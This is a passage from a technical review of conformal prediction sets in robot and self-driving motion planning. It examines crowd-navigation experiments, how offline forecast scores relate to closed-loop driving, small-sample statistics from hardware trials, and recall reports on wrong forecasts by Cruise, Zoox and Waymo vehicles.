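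These bounds make the robot more cautious in a larger crowd, even if nobody in it is harder to predict. To get one score for the whole crowd, the method squares each pedestrian's error, adds the squares and takes the square root. If 12 pedestrians each have an error of 0.2 metres, the score is 0.2 × √12 = 0.69 metres, and the planner keeps that margin from each of them. With three pedestrians, the margin would be 0.35 metres. Lindemann and colleagues instead use the largest error, which would be 0.2 metres in both cases.

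Margins this large would often leave MPC without a feasible plan if they were hard constraints, so *CoCoNav* separates planning from checking. An MPC planner first proposes a path, penalizing margin violations but not forbidding them. A second module then checks whether the path stays at least the required clearance plus the error bound away from every tracked pedestrian at all 12 steps. If it doesn't, the module checks a short list of alternatives in the same way, such as holding position, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no verified action.

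The accompanying theorem counts these moments openly. In the long run, the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

δ + r + (share of steps with an untracked pedestrian) + (share of steps with no verified action),

where δ is the permitted miss rate and r shrinks over time, though only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The last share is likely to be largest in dense crowds. The paper reports no figure for it and no coverage rate, so the bound has no known value in these tests.

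The robot reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and collided in two. With 12 pedestrians, it succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and collided in one, so the true collision rate could be as high as about 15%. A version of Dixit and colleagues' adaptive planner never reached its goal in time against eight oncoming pedestrians, because its prediction regions had grown too large.

There were only ten runs for each crowd, so small differences mean little. When the random crowd of eight was run again for another comparison, *CoCoNav* collided in two runs instead of one. In that comparison, the checking step increased the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres and lengthened the trip from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds. The increase in distance could be due to chance.

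Twelve people in 100 square metres is also a sparse crowd. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested a robot among up to 21 pedestrians in nine square metres, about 20 times the density. Their robot uses no prediction sets, but the results show another way density can cause failure. They trained its neural network with 11 to 16 pedestrians, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in 96.2% of episodes with 11 pedestrians and 86.4% with 21.

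The network had a fixed number of input slots, some of which were always empty during training. In one variant, extra pedestrians could fill those slots. Its success rate was 94.8% with 15 pedestrians but fell to 25.4% with 17 and 2.0% with 21, because the network had never learned to use the newly filled inputs. Perfect coverage would not have prevented this, because the failure came from the planner. An engineer who puts conformal radii into a learned planner therefore has to test both the radii and the planner at higher densities.

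### How much simulated pedestrians can reveal

Yao et al. and Rahaman et al. simulate pedestrians or vehicles with simple steering rules, mostly ORCA. Zhang et al. also use a rule-based crowd. *CoCoNav* does not specify how its pedestrians choose their paths.

Whether pedestrians react to the robot strongly affects how often it collides. Yao and colleagues trained one set of networks among pedestrians who ignored the robot and another among pedestrians who steered around it, then tested each set in both crowds. The networks trained among pedestrians who steered around the robot collided in 0.93% of episodes with such pedestrians and in 49.52% with pedestrians who ignored it. The networks trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot collided in 2.93% of episodes with such pedestrians and in 0.08% with pedestrians who steered around it.

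If a planner has a good record among pedestrians who always make way, that is weak evidence that it would be safe around someone looking at a phone. Yao and colleagues' main results are more convincing because they come from a crowd in which not everyone makes way. But their tests with fast walkers and groups cover only changes in behavior that the robot doesn't cause. On a real street, the robot would also affect how people move.

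The calibration and test crowds also tend to come from the same rule for simulating pedestrians, with different settings. In Rahaman and colleagues' corridor, ORCA produced both crowds, and only the speeds and goals changed. Yao and colleagues replaced the rule, but the new crowd turned out to be easier. None of these changes produces a pedestrian who stops to answer a call, turns back for a dropped glove or hesitates at the kerb. Passing such a test shows that a method tolerates a faster or more crowded version of the simulator it was calibrated on. These tests are useful for finding failures, but they can't establish a collision rate for a real square.

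Recorded pedestrians, such as those in Sheng and colleagues' tests, do behave in these ways, but they can't respond to the robot. An engineer could calibrate on footage from one site, run the planner among recordings from another, and count misses and safety violations in the same episodes. Volunteers could also control simulated pedestrians, for example in virtual reality, so that the pedestrians can respond to the robot. The volunteers' behavior would vary more than ORCA allows, though they may take more risks than they would on a street because they know a collision can't hurt them.

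## Comparisons of prediction scores with closed-loop driving results

Developers usually compare trajectory predictors on recordings, because closed-loop tests are slow and their results depend on how the simulated people behave. Several studies have checked whether the models that score best on recordings also produce the best driving. Most of them measure forecast accuracy or the quality of the vehicle's own plan rather than coverage, so they bear on coverage guarantees only by analogy. If better accuracy on recordings doesn't reliably improve driving, engineers have reason to doubt that better coverage on recordings will. Two experiments are more directly relevant because they measure how closely a predictor's estimated uncertainty matches its errors.

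### Displacement error and simulated traffic

The usual accuracy score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the forecast positions ŷ_t and the true positions y_t over the T steps of a forecast:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖.

Final displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the last step. When a predictor outputs several possible trajectories, benchmarks often score only the one closest to the actual path. With six trajectories, the average displacement error (ADE) of the closest one is called minADE₆. ADE ignores direction, so a forecast that puts a car one metre too far along its lane scores the same as one that puts it one metre into the next lane.

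A closed-loop simulation usually starts from a recorded scene, and the planner steers its vehicle from there. In replayed traffic, the other road users follow their recorded paths, and in reactive traffic, a driver model steers them. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, replayed traffic is realistic and repeatable but can't respond to the planner's vehicle, while reactive traffic can respond but may do so unrealistically. A replayed car may drive into the planner's vehicle when it has stopped ahead, so some benchmarks count only collisions that are the fault of the planner's vehicle.

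### Errors on recordings and errors while driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic comparison, tested eight predictors in a simulator with reactive traffic. They ranged from a constant-velocity model to neural networks that used road maps. Each predictor was run with each of two planners. RVO picks a velocity that avoids the forecast collisions over a short time, and DESPOT plans under uncertainty and considers how others may respond. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness over 50 scenarios.

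Tran and colleagues measured static ADE on recordings made in the same simulator and dynamic ADE on the runs in which the predictor was helping to steer the vehicle. If accuracy determined driving performance, the correlation between ADE and the driving score would be −1. Their figures imply that the correlation for static ADE was about 0 with the RVO planner and +0.65 with the DESPOT planner, where larger errors tended to go with better driving. For dynamic ADE, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51. With eight predictors, only the −0.77 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

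They attribute most of the difference to the "dynamics gap", their term for the policy-dependent shift. Here, the shift occurs because a new predictor changes how the vehicle drives.

According to Tran and colleagues, this gap explains 77% of the mismatch between static ADE and driving performance with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. With RVO, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one also explains 70%. The RVO figures add up to more than 100% because Tran and colleagues tested each factor separately and the effects overlap. Driving may also affect prediction error, since dynamic ADE comes from the same runs as the driving score, and a vehicle that brakes and swerves may make its neighbours harder to predict.

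Computing time also affected the results. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, it scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity predictor, which takes about a millisecond, and 0.616 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds. With 30 times as long to compute, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753. So most of HiVT's disadvantage came from leaving the planner too little time. Slow conformal methods could have the same problem, and coverage calculated on recordings would not reflect it.

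### Smaller predictors that drive as well

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors in 50 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. They chose scenes in which the vehicle and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. They replayed the recorded traffic, so the other road users behaved the same way in every predictor's test.

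The forecasts came from three neural networks (Wayformer, MTR and Autobot), a smaller version of each with 50% to 86% fewer parameters, and an oracle that supplies each road user's true future path. One of the two planners used only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate responses to several forecasts and delayed choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene with an at-fault collision scores 0.

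| Predictor | minADE₆ on held-out recordings | minADE₆ in the simulated scenes | Score, single-forecast planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
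| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 |

MTR-Mini ranked fifth of the six networks in accuracy on held-out recordings but first in driving with the contingency planner. For that planner, the rank correlation between accuracy and driving score is about 0.26 when accuracy is measured on the held-out recordings and 0.60 when it is measured on the simulated scenes. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order.) Six networks are too few to establish either figure, but the difference is in the same direction as in Tran and colleagues' results. Other drivers' reactions can't explain the difference here, because the traffic was replayed. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to harder scenes.

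The test gives little reason to use MTR instead of the smaller MTR-Mini, but it doesn't show that MTR-Mini drives better. With the contingency planner, MTR had four collisions in 50 scenes and MTR-Mini had one. Three extra scenes with a score of 0 can lower the average by up to 0.06, which is more than the 0.032 difference between the two networks' averages.

With the oracle's perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner still collided in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the contingency planner. Perfect forecasts have 100% coverage even with a radius of zero, so prediction errors can't explain those collisions. The single-forecast planner penalizes getting close to others, but progress along the route can outweigh the penalty.

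The planner also determined which properties of a forecast mattered. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one step to the next as Wayformer's or MTR's. Autobot did especially badly with the single-forecast planner, which had to keep changing its path. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency across steps and driving performance with their two planners.

### Scoring the vehicle's own plan

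End-to-end driving systems turn camera images directly into a plan for the vehicle, so benchmarks score the plan. NAVSIM does this on recorded scenes. It takes one four-second plan, simulates the vehicle following it through replayed traffic, and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)/12.

NC falls to zero for an at-fault collision with another road user, and DAC falls to zero if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. TTC rewards staying at least one second from a collision, C rewards comfort and EP rewards progress. Bench2Drive instead has the system drive 220 short routes in CARLA among reactive traffic. It multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

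*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results and found eight methods with scores on both benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations with the Bench2Drive driving score.

| Offline measure | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| Whole NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
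| Drivable area (DAC) | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs of values that Wang and colleagues list for displacement error actually give a correlation of −0.14, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The correlation of 0.90 is clearly above zero, although with eight methods its rough 95% interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98.

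However, the 0.90 correlation doesn't show that offline safety scores predict safe driving. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation from a formula that multiplies DAC by EP and leaves out both collision measures. The collision score varied too little across the eight methods, from 97.8% to 99.5%, to predict much. The driving score also rewards finishing the route, so even a perfect predictor of collisions might correlate only modestly with it.

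SafeDrive is the main exception to the overall pattern. It had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight methods and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. This explanation doesn't fit their own data well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the methods that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the Bench2Drive rules used for these results record slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Driving scores can also vary by about five points between runs of the same system, though SafeDrive was seven points behind the fourth-ranked method.

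### Small deviations that compound

Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations grow into large failures, which they call the snowball effect. A vehicle that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score on NAVSIM. On a longer drive, going this slowly can make it miss a green light and eventually run out of time. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long.

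The same thing can happen with position. A vehicle that drifts 20 centimetres from the path in its training data sees a slightly unfamiliar view, which can make its next plan worse. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tracks this drift by reporting displacement and collisions every half-second up to six seconds.

Distance from a human driver's path poorly predicts which deviations will grow. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from simulated episodes that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed episodes. The paper's correction method moved plans by only centimetres relative to the human path, but raised the closed-loop scores of two driving systems by 16.5 and 9.5 points.

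A similar snowball effect could occur in a planner that relies on prediction sets if a miss leaves the vehicle somewhere its later forecasts are worse. Coverage measured on recordings can't capture this effect, because the recorded vehicle never went there.

### Offline collision scores that point the wrong way

*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its end-to-end driving network on recordings and in closed loop on Bench2Drive. The overall offline score and the progress score correlated positively with closed-loop performance. The collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer on recordings tended to drive worse.

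Guo and colleagues suggest that replayed traffic is responsible for the negative correlation. Suppose one checkpoint merges into a gap in front of another car. In replayed traffic, that car keeps its recorded speed and hits the merging vehicle, so the plan counts as a collision. In reactive traffic, the driver brakes and the merge succeeds. A checkpoint that never merges gets a perfect collision score in replay but may get stuck on the route. However, if a real driver failed to brake, the replay would have represented the risk correctly. The negative correlation therefore depends partly on how readily the simulated drivers yield.

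Replayed traffic can also make a plan look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that narrowly cuts in front of another. In replay, the other car continues on its recorded path, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve and cause a different collision.

### Why the studies disagree

In both studies of end-to-end systems, progress and the overall offline score correlated with better closed-loop driving. The studies' collision correlations differ in sign, but one study's correlation of 0.45 came from only eight methods, so the true value could be slightly below zero. The other study's 20 checkpoints came from versions of a single system, so they aren't 20 independent observations. A study would need about 29 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

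Another difference between the studies is that Wang and colleagues compare seven methods with different networks, sensors and training data, while Guo and colleagues compare checkpoints from the training of one design, iPad. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which offline loss and closed-loop failures were related by a regular curve within one family of networks but not across families. This may explain why displacement error was almost useless for ranking the seven methods, yet iPad checkpoints with lower displacement error tended to drive better.

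The choice of offline measure matters even for a single system. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converted predicted steering, throttle and braking commands into the paths they would produce. Errors in those paths matched closed-loop success better than errors in the individual commands.

Both studies of end-to-end systems compare offline collision scores with closed-loop driving scores and success rates, rather than with collision rates alone. Driving scores and success rates also fall when a vehicle gets stuck. The studies are good evidence that an offline safety score can't replace a driving test, but they don't show how well such a score predicts collisions.

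### Calibration and driving

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing coverage on the road. Their planner keeps the vehicle out of ellipses that should contain the other vehicles with a chosen probability. They tested it in nuPlan with reactive traffic and measured each predictor's calibration error, which is the average gap between its stated and actual coverage over many probability levels. The results below are for eight-second forecasts.

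| Predictor | Displacement error, best of five | Calibration error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Trajectron++ and HAICU had the same calibration error, but their driving scores differed by too much to be chance. One likely reason is that HAICU's ellipses were smaller, which left the planner much more room. According to the entropies that Shah and colleagues report, HAICU's typical ellipse had less than a sixth of the area of Trajectron++'s. They also show a scene in which Trajectron++ failed to predict another vehicle's right turn, so its ellipses were in the wrong place.

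Shah and colleagues conclude that negative log-likelihood (log loss applied to forecast positions) and entropy predict driving performance better than displacement error does. But the constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst negative log-likelihood, 1,720 against 3.29 for Trajectron++, and still led to better driving than Trajectron++ did. The comparison covers only three predictors, which is too few to establish which measure is best.

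They also multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from one quarter to five, which changes coverage without moving the forecasts. If a predictor's 90% ellipses are exactly right, a factor of one third cuts their coverage to about 54%, and a factor of five raises it to almost 100%. HAICU's ellipses were too large to begin with, so their coverage would have fallen less at one third. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.77 at one third, 0.73 with no change and 0.64 at five. The unchanged predictor had scored 0.79 in the main comparison, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Higher coverage didn't improve the overall score, and very high coverage probably lowered it. The safety measure, time to collision, was too noisy to show a trend.

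Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues provide stronger evidence that calibration matters. They compare the standard training objective with the new one in 16 cases, which is enough for a rough correlation. Larger improvements in calibration tended to go with larger falls in collisions, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 between the change in calibration error and the change in collision rate. The correlation between the change in ADE and the change in collision rate is about −0.13. In one case, ADE rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres while calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.060, and the collision rate fell from 20% to 9%.

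This correlation was measured under conditions that favour offline scores. The pedestrians were replayed from recordings, and the training and test data came from the same scenes. The comparisons also share scenes and predictors, so they aren't independent. The robot took a longer path in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that some of the benefit came from greater caution.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) reports a related experiment that varied the target coverage directly, although the uncertainty was in the robot's own motion. With a higher target, the planner found a plan less often, but the robot completed its task more reliably when a plan was found. An average over all attempts can hide this trade-off, just as a driving score can fall because a vehicle is safer but slower.

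### Using offline coverage as a safety measure

Coverage on recordings is useful for rejecting a predictor. If regions meant to contain 90% of true positions contain only 60% in ordinary traffic, the planner's margins are wrong even before the vehicle's actions affect other road users. Coverage is much less useful for choosing between predictors that both meet their target, because their regions can differ greatly in size and their misses can occur in different places. An engineer should at least report region size alongside coverage and count misses separately for agents close to the vehicle's path.

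The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing at least one test on real recordings with one in reactive closed-loop simulation. Using both also makes sense for coverage, since we can check how the planner copes with realistic movement in replayed traffic and whether coverage changes when other road users react to the planned vehicle in simulation.

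Tuning a system to an offline score makes the score less informative. Several end-to-end systems already use rule-based scores from recorded scenes as training rewards, according to *LaWanle* (2026). *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which this kind of training increased progress but reduced safety margins. An engineer who repeatedly adjusts a predictor to get the smallest regions with 90% coverage on the same recordings could have a similar problem. Fresh calibration data would correct only the part of the problem caused by overfitting to those recordings.

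A direct test would keep the predictor and planner fixed, change only the target coverage, and record closed-loop coverage, collisions and failures to reach the goal at each setting. Moroncelli and Roveda's robot arm test came close, but its obstacle did not react to the arm. For road vehicles, the test would need traffic that reacts to the vehicle and enough runs to count collisions separately from the overall driving score.

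## Records from physical robots and road vehicles

Trials on physical robots involve real people, so the results don't depend on a simulator's rule for how people move and react. But each run takes time and supervision, so teams do few of them, and some papers describe their trials without reporting any counts. Robotaxi operators have driven enough to encounter rare situations, but their recall reports describe only the forecasts that went badly wrong.

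### Robots among people

The planner in *CoCoNav* ran on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera. The robot's onboard computers detected pedestrians 10 times a second and ran the planner 50 times a second. The paper doesn't report a coverage rate or the number of runs, people or collisions, and refers readers to a video for details. It concludes that the behaviour seen in simulation transfers to a real robot, but without those figures, the trials mainly show that the software is fast enough to run on board.

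Yao and colleagues put their learned planner on a small wheeled robot, without further training, and tested it on an outdoor terrace of more than 15 by 20 metres. In one of the four scenes they describe, the robot slowed for a person crossing its path and passed behind them. In another, it reached its goal through a dense crowd, and in a third it kept moving towards a goal that stayed five metres ahead.

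In the fourth scene, a person walked in circles around the robot. The predictor didn't forecast this, so the adaptive regions grew much larger for later steps than for earlier ones. When the person stood still, the regions shrank to almost nothing within about three seconds. The method is meant to behave this way, but such small regions leave the robot with almost no margin if the person starts walking again.

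Yao and colleagues picked these scenes as representative. They don't report how many runs they made, how many ended in a collision, or what the coverage was on the terrace. They also don't say that their coverage figures of 90% to 92% come from the robot trials. They plan larger trials that would also record how often a person has to intervene.

Even a robot that logged its own coverage would have an incomplete record. It could compare a forecast only with the position its sensors later measured, and only for people it had detected. A pedestrian it never detected would have no prediction set, so she couldn't count as a miss. The laser-based detector on the terrace robot scored 70.3% in its developers' tests for average precision, which penalises both missed people and false alarms. Yao and colleagues list missed people among their system's limitations. *CoCoNav*'s calibration also doesn't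 account for errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

### How much thirty runs can show

Suppose a team does report its runs, and there were 30 without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

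which is 9.5% for n = 30. A robot that hits somebody in nearly one run in ten could therefore pass the test. To bring the bound down to 5%, the team would need 59 runs without a collision. It would need 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

These figures assume independent runs. Thirty crossings with the same five volunteers provide less information than thirty with strangers, because someone who walks predictably once will probably do so again, and the volunteers also learn how the robot behaves.

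Episode coverage is just as hard to check. Suppose an engineer promises 95% coverage but the robot achieves only 90%, so twice as many episodes contain a miss as promised. In about 65% of 30-episode tests, the robot would still have misses in three episodes or fewer. It may make thousands of forecasts during a test, but errors within an episode are related, so those forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

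### A walking robot among chairs

The longer version of *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) provides a more complete hardware record, though its robot met no people. Mei, Dixit and colleagues tested the method described earlier, which enlarges the boxes around chairs to cover them from every viewpoint, on a four-legged robot in a room of eight by eight metres. The guarantee was that the robot would be safe in at least 85% of new rooms.

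They again compared it with a version calibrated on the average viewpoint. Calibrating for every viewpoint enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side, compared with 0.02 metres for the average viewpoint. A misdetection means the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at some moment in the run.

| Average speed | Calibrated for | Rooms | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
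|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | Every viewpoint | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 m/s | Average viewpoint | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 1.5 m/s | Every viewpoint | 15 | Not logged | 3 |
| 1.5 m/s | Average viewpoint | 15 | Not logged | 10 |

The figure of two rooms follows from the 93.3% reduction in misdetections that Mei and colleagues report.

At the lower speed, the robot collided in three of 30 rooms, which is within the 15% that the guarantee allows. This only weakly supports the guarantee, because a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would do at least this well about a third of the time. This robot's true rate could be as high as 24%. The evidence that the two versions differ is much stronger, because the gap between three rooms with collisions and 15 is too large to be chance.

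Mei and colleagues recorded the chairs' true positions with motion-capture cameras, so they could count misdetections and collisions in the same runs. With the version calibrated on the average viewpoint, the robot misjudged a chair in every room but hit one in only half of them. With the larger boxes, more rooms had a collision than a misdetection, so at least one collision happened even though the map was right. The theorem rules out such a collision only if the robot knows its own position and moves as planned.

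The fast runs had collisions in three of 15 rooms (20%), which is above the limit, but a true rate of 15% would produce three or more about 40% of the time. Mei and colleagues didn't log the chairs' positions in these runs because recording slowed the robot down, so nobody can tell whether the extra speed led to more misdetections or just left less time to stop. The robot with the larger boxes reached its goal in eight of the 15 rooms, and the other reached it in five.

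The guarantee also did not strictly apply to many of these rooms. Mei and colleagues calibrated in simulated rooms with one to five chairs. The real rooms had four to eight in the slow runs and six in all the fast ones, and some layouts included hidden chairs or narrow gaps. Staying near the target under those conditions is a good result, but it can't be attributed to the theorem.

A margin of 0.73 metres would normally make indoor navigation very difficult, since it leaves the planner about 0.4 metres of a gap 1.8 metres wide. The robot recovers space by moving. It keeps only the overlap of all the enlarged boxes it has drawn around a chair, and this overlap shrinks with each new view. If every box contains the whole chair, whatever the viewpoint, the overlap does too. This works because chairs stay still, whereas a box around a pedestrian's position two seconds ago may not contain her now.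 Mei and colleagues leave moving agents to future work, so this trial tests the shift that a planner causes in its own perception errors, not the shift it causes in other people's behaviour.

### Road vehicles with wrong forecasts

In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the recall of a driverless fleet can consist of a software update. The reports are the companies' own accounts. The reports below about wrong forecasts in driverless vehicles give no coverage level and don't show whether the software used conformal guarantees or any other kind of prediction set. But they describe in more detail than most simulation papers how a forecast led to a collision.

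Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise vehicle was turning left across oncoming traffic. A car was approaching at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The Cruise vehicle had started its turn when its software predicted that the car would turn right, into the vehicle's path, so the Cruise vehicle braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The car instead left its lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise vehicle's right rear side. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver.

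Cruise argues that the vehicle had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to cause a serious collision. A prediction set that included both the right turn and the straight path might not have helped at that point, because the vehicle may have had no feasible plan that avoided both. It had more options before it entered the intersection. It is unclear from Cruise's account whether the driver went straight because the vehicle had stopped, which would make this a case of an agent reacting to the planner.

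Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. An estimate based on one event is imprecise, and the true rate could be nearly five times as high, or about one in 26,000 turns. That figure covers only this kind of collision, which would almost never occur in a laboratory trial of 30 runs.

A collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 has a clearer link to the other driver's reaction. A car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to yield. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" and a path based on it, which left the vehicle unable to respond in time.

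If the driver stopped because the robotaxi was coming, the robotaxi helped make its own forecast wrong. This isn't necessarily a policy-dependent shift, because drivers leaving a driveway often give way to traffic, and ordinary recordings contain many examples. The predictor may just have put too much probability on one of two common outcomes.

Zoox found that the problem would occur only above 40 mph, and it returned its vehicles to slower roads before finishing the software update. The report doesn't separate speed's effect on the forecast from its effect on the time left to brake. If the forecast was just as wrong at 35 mph, the error would have been harmless there but caused a collision on a faster road, and a coverage figure would count both cases the same.

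Software can also cause a collision by braking for one that it wrongly predicts. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle with a safety driver did this in San Francisco, braking unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle approaching quickly from behind hit it. A planner with larger prediction sets might brake like this more often. In the usual calculation, a robot is safer if it keeps further from the trajectories it predicts, but this leaves out the traffic behind it.

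### When the error starts before the forecast

Most conformal guarantees for planners assume the agents' current positions are known. In March 2023, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco was following an articulated bus that was pulling out from a stop. The vehicle's sensors had picked up both halves, but then the rear half hid the front half, and the bus began to slow. The software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the vehicle braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

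Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the collision to prediction, but the forecast relied on a wrong estimate of something the vehicle's sensors could no longer detect. Calibrating the predictor on complete, correctly labelled tracks would have left this kind of error out of the radius. The radius would account for it if engineers measured errors in the whole system's output, including errors on the hidden parts of objects, and the calibration data contained enough such scenes.

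Better coverage of trajectory forecasts would not prevent the faults behind some recalls, because those faults don't involve a forecast. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a stopped or very slow vehicle that could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. In July 2026, Zoox reported that its software might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

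### One truck, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

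According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that was out of line with the vehicle pulling it. The report gives neither the predicted path nor the path the planner chose, so we can't trace in more detail how the prediction affected the plan. The recall covered 444 driving systems with the same weakness.

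A miss probability for each encounter doesn't describe this kind of failure. Suppose 100 vehicles from one fleet pass a tow truck every day, and 1% of their forecasts miss. If the misses are independent, about one vehicle a day has a miss, and ten or more have one on fewer than one day in a million. Suppose instead that one tow truck in 100 makes every copy of the predictor miss. On 99 days out of 100 no vehicle has a miss, and on the remaining day all 100 do. Coverage is 99% in both cases, but the effects on a city would be very different.

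Marginal coverage permits the second pattern because it averages over trucks. After the first Waymo vehicle hit the pickup, the fleet's average coverage was little guide to whether the next vehicle would predict the pickup's path correctly, since that vehicle ran the same software and faced the same odd shape. Adaptive prediction sets would not have helped if each vehicle adjusted only its own, because the second vehicle had not yet mispredicted this truck. For them to help, the first vehicle would have had to pass on its error within minutes.

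Calibration before deployment would probably not have helped either. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, so a calibration set of several thousand scenes might well contain no example of it. One or two examples would hardly change a 95% radius, so a fleet could hit the same truck twice even with a valid 95% guarantee.

Shared software also lets an operator repair every vehicle at once. Cruise updated its fleet two days after the bus collision. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles, then released new software to the fleet eight to nine days after the crash in Las Vegas. Waymo began its update nine days after the two contacts and finished about a month after them. If an update changes the predictor, however, the old calibration errors no longer describe it. An operator that relied on conformal regions would have to recalculate them for the new software, because the coverage guarantee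 would otherwise apply only to the old predictor.
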